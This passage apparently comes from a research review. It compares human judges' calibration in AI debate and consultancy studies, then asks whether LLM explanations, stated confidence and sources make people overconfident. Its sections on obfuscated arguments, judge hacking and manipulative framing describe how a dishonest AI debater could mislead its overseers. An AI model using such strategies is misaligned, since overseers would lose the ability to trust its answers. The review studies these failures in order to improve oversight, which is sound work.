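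The other two experiments used factual claims that people might already have views on. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, who questioned two GPT-4o debaters and then judged whether a claim about the disease was true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as 3D-printed organs and supersonic flight, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. It had 507 participants across five experiments, but only 92 of them simply judged a debate on the question they were asked, and 80 judged a consultancy. The others answered a question related to the one debated, or discussed the debate with other people or with AIs.

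| Study | Verdicts (debate / consultancy) | Confidence collected | Accuracy (debate / consultancy) | Calibration (debate / consultancy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 154 / 96 | Probability | 84% / 74% | ECE 0.11 / 0.17 |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 87 / 76 | Probability | 78% / 80% | ECE 0.16 / 0.17 |
| Khan and colleagues | 953 in total | Probability, 5% to 95% only | 88% / 78% | Lower Brier score in debate |
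| Rahman and colleagues | 448 / 448 | Rating from 0 to 100 | 70% / 60% | Brier score 0.231 / 0.335 |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 / 80 | Rating from 0 to 100 | 58% / 49% | Rating minus accuracy: 10 / 25 points |

### How much did debate improve confidence?

Judges were better calibrated with debate in every comparison in the table, but the evidence is uneven. In Michael and colleagues' study, the ECE was 0.06 lower in debate than in consultancy when the debaters were human. The standard error of accuracy is about 3 percentage points for those debates and 4.5 for the consultancies, so a gap of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. Small samples also inflate the ECE, which may have widened the gap because there were fewer consultancies than debates.

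The same study scored judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, which penalizes confident errors severely. Excluding a small penalty for extra rounds, judges averaged about −0.8 in human debate and slightly below −1 in human consultancy. Always saying 50% would score exactly −1, so the consultancy judges did slightly worse than that, even though they chose the right answer 74% of the time. Debate judges were right 84% of the time and would have scored better (about −0.63) if they had reported 84% confidence in every answer they chose. A few errors at very high confidence can lower the average this much.

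With GPT-4 as the debater, the final ECEs were almost identical, possibly because GPT-4 was a poor opponent. It used only about a quarter of its quotation allowance, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges rated how well GPT-4 debaters responded to each other at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. If an opponent rarely exposes false claims, judges learn little when it leaves a claim unchallenged, and debate becomes much like consultancy. When Michael and colleagues included the probabilities that judges gave at every turn, AI debate had the lowest ECE of all. This was largely because many of those probabilities were between 50% and 60%, where judges were calibrated mainly because they admitted they didn't know.

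Khan and colleagues' debaters were better at quoting evidence, and their judges had lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy. Individual judges also differed less in debate. Much of the variation in consultancy came from sessions in which the consultant was wrong, because some judges were much easier to mislead than others. An organisation that uses debate may therefore depend less on which judges it hires. Judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a transcript, which suggests that having an opposing debater mattered more than being able to ask questions.

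A lower Brier score does not by itself show better calibration, because the score also improves when judges are more accurate. Rahman and colleagues' results can be used to roughly separate the two effects. A judge who reported the group's average accuracy every time would score 0.210 in debate and 0.240 in consultancy. The actual scores were 0.231 and 0.335. So about 0.03 of debate's 0.104 advantage comes from higher accuracy, and the remaining 0.07 comes from confidence that better matched whether the judges' verdicts were correct. Judges who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is much better than the consultancy score and only slightly worse than the debate score. Judges in both conditions were still overconfident, most of all when they gave ratings above 80.

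Both scores may look worse than they should if some judges did not read the rating scale as a probability, but this is less likely to explain the difference between the scores, because both groups used the same scale. The changes in ratings also favor debate. Among people with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 points in consultancy but only 9.9 in debate.

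In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy had an even clearer effect on confidence:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

Confidence ratings exceeded accuracy by 17 points before the debate and by 10 points afterwards. In consultancy, the gap grew from 6 points to 25. The size of each gap is uncertain because the ratings are not probabilities, but people who saw a consultancy clearly became more confident without becoming more accurate.

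The gain in accuracy from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started well below chance. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, and blind guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Because the debate and consultancy groups started 10 points apart in accuracy, the changes within each group are more informative than their final accuracies. Among debate judges, 21% moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% moved the other way, while among consultancy judges about equal numbers moved in each direction.

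When some participants went on to discuss the debate in small groups, their confidence rose again, from 65.8 to 71.1, while their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Discussing the evidence with others evidently doesn't have the same effect as hearing an opponent attack it.

### Can developers keep only the confident verdicts?

Khan and colleagues had judges read finished debate transcripts. When verdicts below 75% confidence were dropped, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, which halved the error rate. Debate verdicts were more accurate than consultancy verdicts at every confidence threshold.

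About 77% of the dropped verdicts must have been right, given that 88% of all verdicts and 94% of the kept ones were, although judges had less than 75% confidence in them. A laboratory that threw them away would lose over a third of its labels. It could instead send these questions to a second judge or keep the labels with less weight.

Filtering by confidence worked less well in the other studies. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts. Their 12% error rate was more than double the 5% maximum that such confidence implies. Carro and colleagues pooled people who judged debates alone with people who later discussed them in groups. Accuracy rose from 61.3% without a filter to 74.0% at confidence ratings of 75 or more, and to 75.0% at 85 or more, a threshold that only 27.6% of verdicts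 met. The 75.0% figure probably rests on about 60 verdicts, so the one-point gain from the stricter threshold means very little.

The same threshold of 75 therefore gave 94% accuracy in one study and 74% in another. A developer cannot expect a published threshold to give the published accuracy. Someone has to test it on questions with known answers, with the judges, debaters and confidence scale that will be used in practice.

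### Why do the errors go in different directions?

Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were underconfident, while Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident. In Michael and colleagues' debates between humans, judges were underconfident when their confidence was below 90% and overconfident when it was above. No experiment has varied the possible causes one at a time, but several fit parts of the pattern.

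The confidence scale must account for some of the difference. Khan and colleagues capped judges' confidence at 95%. The verdicts that their filter kept were 94% accurate, so judges could have been overconfident on them by at most one percentage point on average. Michael and colleagues let judges approach 100%, and found overconfidence between 90% and 100% in all four of their conditions. The cap cannot explain all of the difference, because judges in the capped study were also underconfident when they reported confidence below 75%, where they could have reported a higher number without reaching the cap.

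The random error that Erev, Wallsten and Budescu described in confidence reports could produce the mixture that Michael and colleagues found. If so, lowering only the highest reports would help more than telling judges to be less confident in general.

The results also resemble the hard–easy effect. Judges were underconfident where they were right 88% of the time, showed a mixed pattern at 84%, and were overconfident at 70%. But the four studies differ in so many other ways that this ordering may be a coincidence.

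Another plausible cause is whether judges had evidence they could trust. In the QuALITY studies, a verified quotation could settle a question, and 81% of the judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they relied mostly on quotations. Carro and colleagues' debates had no verified quotations. In one, a debater correctly said that Concorde had begun passenger service in 1976, and the opponent insisted that nobody had achieved reliable supersonic passenger flight. A judge who knew nothing about Concorde would have had to choose between two fluent assertions. But verified quotations don't guarantee good calibration, since Michael and colleagues' judges had them and were still overconfident at the top of the confidence scale.

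Prior beliefs probably matter more. Almost nobody has an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story, and in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates the judge started between 45% and 55% confident. In Carro and colleagues' study, 45 of the debate judges began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Debate raised the share of these judges who answered the specific question correctly from 20% to 44%. Their mean confidence rating also rose, from 61 to 70, even though most of them were still wrong.

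Practice and selection may have helped Khan and colleagues' judges, who had completed many earlier judgements, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants each had only one session. Feedback is a less convincing explanation, because Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every session and still found overconfidence, while Khan and colleagues stopped giving feedback after the initial training. The wording of the debates alone does not explain why Khan and colleagues' judges were cautious, because GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same transcripts.

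### Does debate win only because the other adviser is so bad?

In all four studies, researchers assigned the consultant's answer, which was wrong about half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this design as a worst case for RLHF, in which a model argues persuasively whether or not it is right. The design also gives judges the same starting odds in consultancy as in debate. But people seldom use an AI that is wrong half the time. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, who tested debate with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

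Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy results separately for correct and incorrect consultants, so the objection can be tested. Judges reached the right verdict in 84% of the 218 sessions with a correct consultant and in 37% of the 230 sessions with an incorrect one. They reached the right verdict in 70% of debates, where one side is always right and the other always wrong. All of debate's advantage therefore comes from cases in which the consultant would have been wrong, and when the consultant was right, adding a second debater made judges less accurate.

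If judges kept responding to right and wrong consultants in the same way, their accuracy would depend on the adviser's as follows:

| How often the adviser is right | Judges in consultancy | Judges in debate | Always accepting the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

Debate would lose its advantage once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. That break-even point depends on how deceptive the adviser is. Human consultants in Michael and colleagues' study fooled judges in 40% of the sessions in which they argued for the wrong answer, and by a similar calculation the break-even point there is about 86%. With the study's GPT-4 consultants, by contrast, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, apparently because it lied so badly that judges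 could tell.

Judges' calibration in the consultancy baseline also depends on how often the consultant is right. Rahman and colleagues' judges sided with the consultant in 73% of sessions, and only 56% of those verdicts were right. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would make 92% of those verdicts right, and the same confidence might look reasonable. The large difference in Brier scores therefore shows that debate protects judges from an adviser who is often wrong, but not that watching a debate would improve the calibration of people judging an ordinary, mostly reliable assistant.

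These projections assume that judges would not adjust to a more reliable adviser. If they knew it was usually right, they would probably trust it more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The calculation also treats the debate verdict as final, whereas a well-calibrated overseer would combine it with what they already know about the AI. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a debate verdict is right 70% of the time. The probability that the AI is right rises to about 95% if the verdict agrees with it, and falls only to about 79% if the verdict disagrees. At that level of accuracy, a debate could show which answers an expert needs to check, but it should not overturn them.

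A fairer test would let the AI choose which answer to defend, as in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues ran this test with AI judges on nine tasks. In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. In open debate, where a second AI attacked the chosen answer, judges did slightly worse when the choice was right and much better when it was wrong. Human judges showed the same trade-off in the COVID-19 experiment, but none of the four human studies includes open consultancy.

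Comparing people with their own earlier answers avoids the problem of the baseline. By that measure, debate still raised accuracy from 63% to 70% on the COVID-19 claims and from 41% to 58% on the scientific ones. But giving people useful facts in any form might raise it as much. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with letting the AI judge answer alone. Debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed on tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics and logic.

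### Arguments that nobody can fault

Trusting a claim because it went unanswered assumes that a capable opponent could find any error in it. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on getting correct answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts. Human debates in that research, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions, exposed a problem known as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with many parts, and both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can confidently say which step contains the mistake.

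If an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and a judge has time to check three, the judge has a 3% chance of finding the error. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, sound argument. In the formula above, r is then zero, so an unanswered claim should leave the judge at 50%. A judge who still expects the opponent to catch 90% of errors will report 91%.

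Obfuscated arguments are therefore a problem for judges' calibration as much as for their accuracy. Michael and colleagues hope that judges who can report probabilities will respond to a confusing debate with low confidence, so that nobody acts on a wrong answer. They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their own debates, where a quotation could often settle the matter. But this safeguard requires judges not to be confidently wrong, and their judges' confidence was least reliable when it was high.

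Judges could instead decide only when one side has positively proved its case. That would protect them from being misled by arguments an opponent can't fault, but they would lose the extra evidence that an opponent's silence was supposed to supply. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a theoretical alternative. It changes the rules of recursive debate, in which the debaters break a hard problem into simpler ones, to make obfuscation less effective. The theory gives no basis for inferring how confident human judges would be in such a debate.

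### Errors that judges share

Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that dishonest debaters could also win by exploiting judges' systematic mistakes, a failure known as judge hacking. If most judges find a false idea intuitive, the debater who defends it can appeal to that intuition every time, whereas errors that fall randomly on both sides help a debater little. In Michael and colleagues' study, the dishonest debater had appealed to the judge's false intuition in 29% of the human debates that judges got wrong.

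High confidence does not protect against errors of this kind, because an argument that fits a judge's intuitions will tend to make the judge both wrong and confident. Agreement among judges who share the intuition would not protect against them either. The four experiments may understate the danger, because nobody had trained the debaters over many rounds to find the weaknesses of a particular group of judges. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters did not discover.

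A debater could manipulate a judge even if the judge's verdict is correct and well calibrated. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) use a theoretical model to argue that a debater can win honestly while choosing and framing true evidence to influence the judge's beliefs about other matters.

### Testing a larger gap in ability

Hiding a story from judges gives the debaters an artificial advantage in knowledge, because most judges would understand the story if they could read it. A judge of a more capable AI might see the whole argument and still be unable to follow it. Researchers at New York University tried to recreate that situation by asking people who could not program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Either two language models argued for opposite outputs, or one model argued for an output chosen at random. Judges reported a probability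 for each answer.

The researchers ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then abandoned the project. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers on easy questions, and on harder ones they made too many mistakes on both sides. Judges did so well in consultancy that there was little deception for debate to correct. The researchers did not count this as evidence against debate, because they had no model that could argue persuasively for wrong answers, which the experiment required.

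Today's models make far fewer programming mistakes, but training them to be honest may still make them unconvincing when they defend a falsehood. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to argue consistently because they expected debaters trained to be truthful to drift towards the same position. When a debater argues weakly for a false answer, judges look more accurate than they would if it argued well, and their confidence may look better justified.

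## Do explanations make people more confident than they should be?

In a debate, an opponent has a reason to attack a bad explanation. Overseers who check a single AI's answer usually see only that AI's own explanation. The explanation could help them notice a mistake by revealing a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. It could also persuade them to accept an answer they can't check.

### What the model's probabilities show and what readers believe

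A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text. Steyvers and colleagues used these probabilities to measure how confident a model was in its answers. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, they took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For short trivia questions, they had a small version of GPT-4o answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

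Participants never saw the model's probabilities and had to judge each answer from the model's explanation. The calibration gap is the difference between the participants' calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC. A large gap means the model's probabilities contain information about its errors that its explanations do not convey.

In the first of the two main experiments, 122 people read the explanations that the models write by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations that varied in stated certainty and length. The researchers told the model to write that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanation was long, short or missing, which left only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

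| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers when wording matched the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, readers of default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, readers when wording matched the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

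With default explanations, readers' AUC was about 0.6 for all three models, only slightly better than chance. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was much larger than the models' on the multiple-choice questions, mainly because of overconfidence, but only slightly larger on trivia. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. For GPT-3.5, their ECE was 0.289, compared with 0.292 for other readers.

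Part of the discrimination gap may come from the scoring, if the analysis followed the printed AUC formula and gave no credit for ties. Giving no credit for ties would have lowered the readers' scores more than the models', because people often repeat round numbers such as 90%, while a model's probabilities are rarely identical.

### Longer explanations and stated certainty

Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only a single sentence. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures how well they did this, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences, and the statistical analysis favoured no difference between the two.

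Both figures are lower than the AUCs in the first experiment, probably because of the phrases used to state certainty in the second. In the second experiment, each question appeared about equally often with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. These phrases strongly affected readers' confidence, so they added variation unrelated to whether the answer was right. The comparison between lengths is still fair because each length had the same mix of phrases.

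Asking a model to express doubt can also change the content of its explanation. In the question about colliding carts, the correct answer was "velocity". When told to explain why it was not sure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they had stuck together. A reader who believed this would doubt a correct answer for a false reason.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

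Since readers respond to stated certainty, a developer could have the model express doubt only when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with data from the second experiment by setting two thresholds on the model's probability and keeping only the ratings where the explanation's wording fit the probability. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations for probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for those between 65% and 75%, and "sure" for anything higher.

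Matching closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. It also closed about 70% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and about half of it for PaLM2. With GPT-4o, readers were better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. A further experiment, in which 81 people read default explanations rewritten to sound more or less certain, gave similar results.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over every threshold setting they tried, including poor ones, was an AUC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, which preserves a little over half of the improvement. A more basic limitation is that no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who used one for weeks might learn to take its expressions of uncertainty more seriously, or might start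 to ignore them.

The remedy also depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in a false answer, matched wording will make readers confident in that answer too. A developer can correct general overconfidence by raising the thresholds for confident wording, if there are questions with known answers to test them on. But no choice of thresholds will help if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

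Developers who can't get a model's probabilities may ask it to state its confidence in words or numbers instead. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found this to be a worse signal. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would answer or abstain than whether the answer was right, while confidence based on probabilities predicted both about equally well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are better calibrated about an answer when it is presented as the user's instead of their own, and recommends presenting it that way when asking for a confidence estimate.

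Better calibration did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognize doubtful answers, which an overseer could at least send to an expert, but they still did not know the correct ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores similarly improved the calibration of people's trust but not their decisions.

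### How much depends on the choice of questions?

Steyvers and colleagues spread their questions evenly across the models' confidence levels, so answers the models were unsure of were more common than in ordinary use. This matters most for GPT-4o, which answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000.

The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, so readers' average confidence in GPT-4o was at most about 63 + 16.5 = 79.5%. If they had been equally confident across all 5,000 questions, they would have underestimated the model's accuracy by at least 5 points. The study therefore gives little reason to expect overconfidence when people read GPT-4o's answers to ordinary trivia questions.

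The choice of questions explains much less of the overconfidence on MMLU. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the selected questions and 63% of the full set. If confidence stayed the same, that 8-point difference would lower the ECE of 26 by at most about 8 points. PaLM2's accuracy was almost the same on both, at 50% and 51%. But newer models make far fewer mistakes on MMLU, so the same confidence would be much more appropriate for them.

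This selection does not explain the models' advantage in discrimination either, since their AUCs on the larger question sets were 0.78, 0.73 and 0.85, close to or higher than those in the experiments.

### Answers with and without an explanation

The first of these experiments had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations added to readers' confidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. Participants then answered each question themselves and rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 7.

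| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Confidence when AI was right | Confidence when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered participants' accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2% but raised their confidence from 4.92 to 5.47. The confidence ratings don't measure exactly how overconfident participants were.

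The questions were unusually misleading because the researchers used only those that fewer than half of 50 pilot participants had answered correctly. This explains why, without explanations or sources, participants agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right. They might have resisted bad explanations better on subjects they knew something about.

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, even though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time and 189 of the 308 never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that difference may be because careful people open more links. When the AI was wrong, sources also raised confidence about as much as explanations did. The links were real and mostly accurate, so the result may not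 hold for an AI that invents its references.

Whether people are more accurate with sources or with explanations depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants' accuracy was about 53% with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If they responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 69% with sources and 72% with explanations. The two would be equal if the AI were right about 75% of the time.

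Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. None of the twelve explanations for right answers had this problem. A reader who starts at 50% and checks for contradictions should therefore reject an answer if the explanation contains one. If it doesn't, the probability that the answer is right rises only to

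$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.75} \approx 0.57$$

Participants noticed some of the contradictions, but they still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and so contained evidence against the answer. They agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

### Do people accept right and wrong advice alike?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already found a similar effect in experiments with 1,626 people. Participants classified beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered LSAT reasoning questions. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that participants could not easily do better by copying it. Everyone who received the AI's help saw its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted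 words or phrases, and for the LSAT it was a short argument written by a person.

Explanations made participants more likely to follow the AI's advice whether or not it was right. The gains in accuracy when the AI was right and the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled out. On beer reviews, accuracy was 88% with explanations of the AI's chosen answer and 89% with the AI's confidence score alone.

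Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misclassified a review, explanations improved accuracy by 5 points. Most of its errors were on reviews that people usually classified correctly by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. They also tried explaining both possible answers when the AI was unsure, which reduced agreement with its doubtful advice but did not significantly improve accuracy.

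The AI's confidence score helped more here than matched wording did on MMLU. With the score, participants classified 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. This is probably because anyone can reread a beer review when the AI is unsure, but few people can work out the answer to an unfamiliar physics question. The researchers did not ask participants how confident they were, so the study directly measures acceptance of the AI's answers but not calibration.

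### A study that found no effect on calibration

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw nothing else, while three others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and learned the right answer.

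The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy and no substantial effect on calibration. They made people follow the AI more often, although only the difference between neutral explanations and no explanation was clearly significant. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase occurred when the AI's prediction was wrong. Extreme persuasion worked no better than the milder kinds, possibly because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

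This result seems to conflict with the rise in confidence that Kim and colleagues found because the two studies measured different things. Marusich and colleagues measured calibration by how steeply accuracy rises with confidence ratings, which is closer to what other studies call discrimination. If explanations had raised every rating by one point without changing accuracy, people would have become more confident without good reason, but the slope would have stayed the same. The study therefore supports the finding that explanations don't help people separate right answers from wrong ones, but it provides little evidence about whether they make people overconfident. The feedback after every decision may also have limited people's confidence.

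Explanations sometimes raise accuracy and confidence together. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a language model's explanations. With explanations, their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence 25% higher, in relative terms. The sample was small, and the study measured confidence on a four-point scale, which can't show whether confidence rose by the right amount.

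### Why a poor explanation can be convincing

One possible reason is fluency. Kim and colleagues point out that people who lack the time or knowledge to assess an argument may judge it by how well it reads. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. To create the explanations for their experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones, and it usually produced a coherent argument.

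Length may also mislead people. A person who writes a long, detailed answer has usually put in some effort and knows something about the subject, so length can be a reasonable clue to quality. It is a poor clue when a model can easily write a hundred words in support of any answer. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive even when they contained no more information. They suspect that RLHF adds to the problem, since people tend to prefer detailed explanations when they compare responses.

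People can miss wrong answers when explanations are short as well as when they are long. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had made some answers wrong by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the medium-length wrong answers, 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. A medium-length answer may give readers enough reasoning to notice that it conflicts with the conclusion, but not so much that they overlook the conflict. But the study included only seven wrong answers, so differences between the questions could explain much of this pattern.

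Any accompanying text may also raise confidence, whatever it says. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with a placebo text in *Quality Without Usefulness* and concluded that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. Their judges were language models, so the test would have to be repeated with people.

Another explanation for overconfidence is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, people feel that they know how a bicycle or a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it in detail, and then their confidence drops sharply. Other researchers similarly found that users who read explanations of how an AI system worked felt that they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

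An explanation that is easy to follow may make overseers feel able to judge an answer when they aren't. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised people's perceived understanding of an AI's decisions, which partly accounted for an increase in their trust. Ratings of perceived understanding don't measure whether people actually understood. A better test would be to have overseers restate the argument in their own words before rating their confidence. If the explanation gave them a false sense of understanding, their confidence should fall when they find that they can't restate the argument.

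### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper compares this with mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may take a long time to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour, but anyone can quickly check a finished colouring. An explanation can work in the same way if the AI finds the answer and the person only has to check it.

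Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier research by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so with just the AI's answer and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, so their theory may have influenced the classification.

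*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence. Its five experiments, with 731 people, varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answers. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, helped by a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit the AI suggested. If the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

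In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted wrong answers less often when the path was highlighted, but highlighting made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the path saves little effort. In a large maze, following a path is much quicker than searching for one. The researchers also tried replacing the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but took more work to check. With these directions, people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation.

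In the most obvious version, the path changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it, so uncritical acceptance is partly a choice.

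The experiments did not measure confidence, but easier checking should also make confidence better calibrated, because finding no error in a highlighted path is much stronger evidence than finding none in a weak web search.

Errors in written explanations are rarely easy to see. Anyone can see that 213 million is not two-thirds of 430 million, but a reader who knows no physics can't tell whether an explanation uses the right law, however clearly it is written. A longer reasoning trace would give that reader more steps to examine, but not the knowledge to check them.

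## Does showing the model's reasoning, or arguments on both sides, help people spot errors?

Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace often includes false starts and self-checks, so it might reveal uncertainty and mistakes that a polished explanation leaves out. Developers could also have a model argue both for and against an answer, which resembles a debate in which neither side replies to the other. Vardhan Palod, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati compared these approaches in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

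### Five ways to present an answer

The participants were high-school graduates who judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Palod and colleagues wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

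- the answer only;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of the trace in under 250 words;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, for which another model received the answer and explained why it was correct;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which that other model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not be.

Some of these presentations may only make people accept more answers, right and wrong alike. The measure d′ separates that willingness to accept from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of how plausible it is, and that the reader accepts answers above a certain threshold. If H is the share of right answers that readers accept and F is the false acceptance rate, then

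$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

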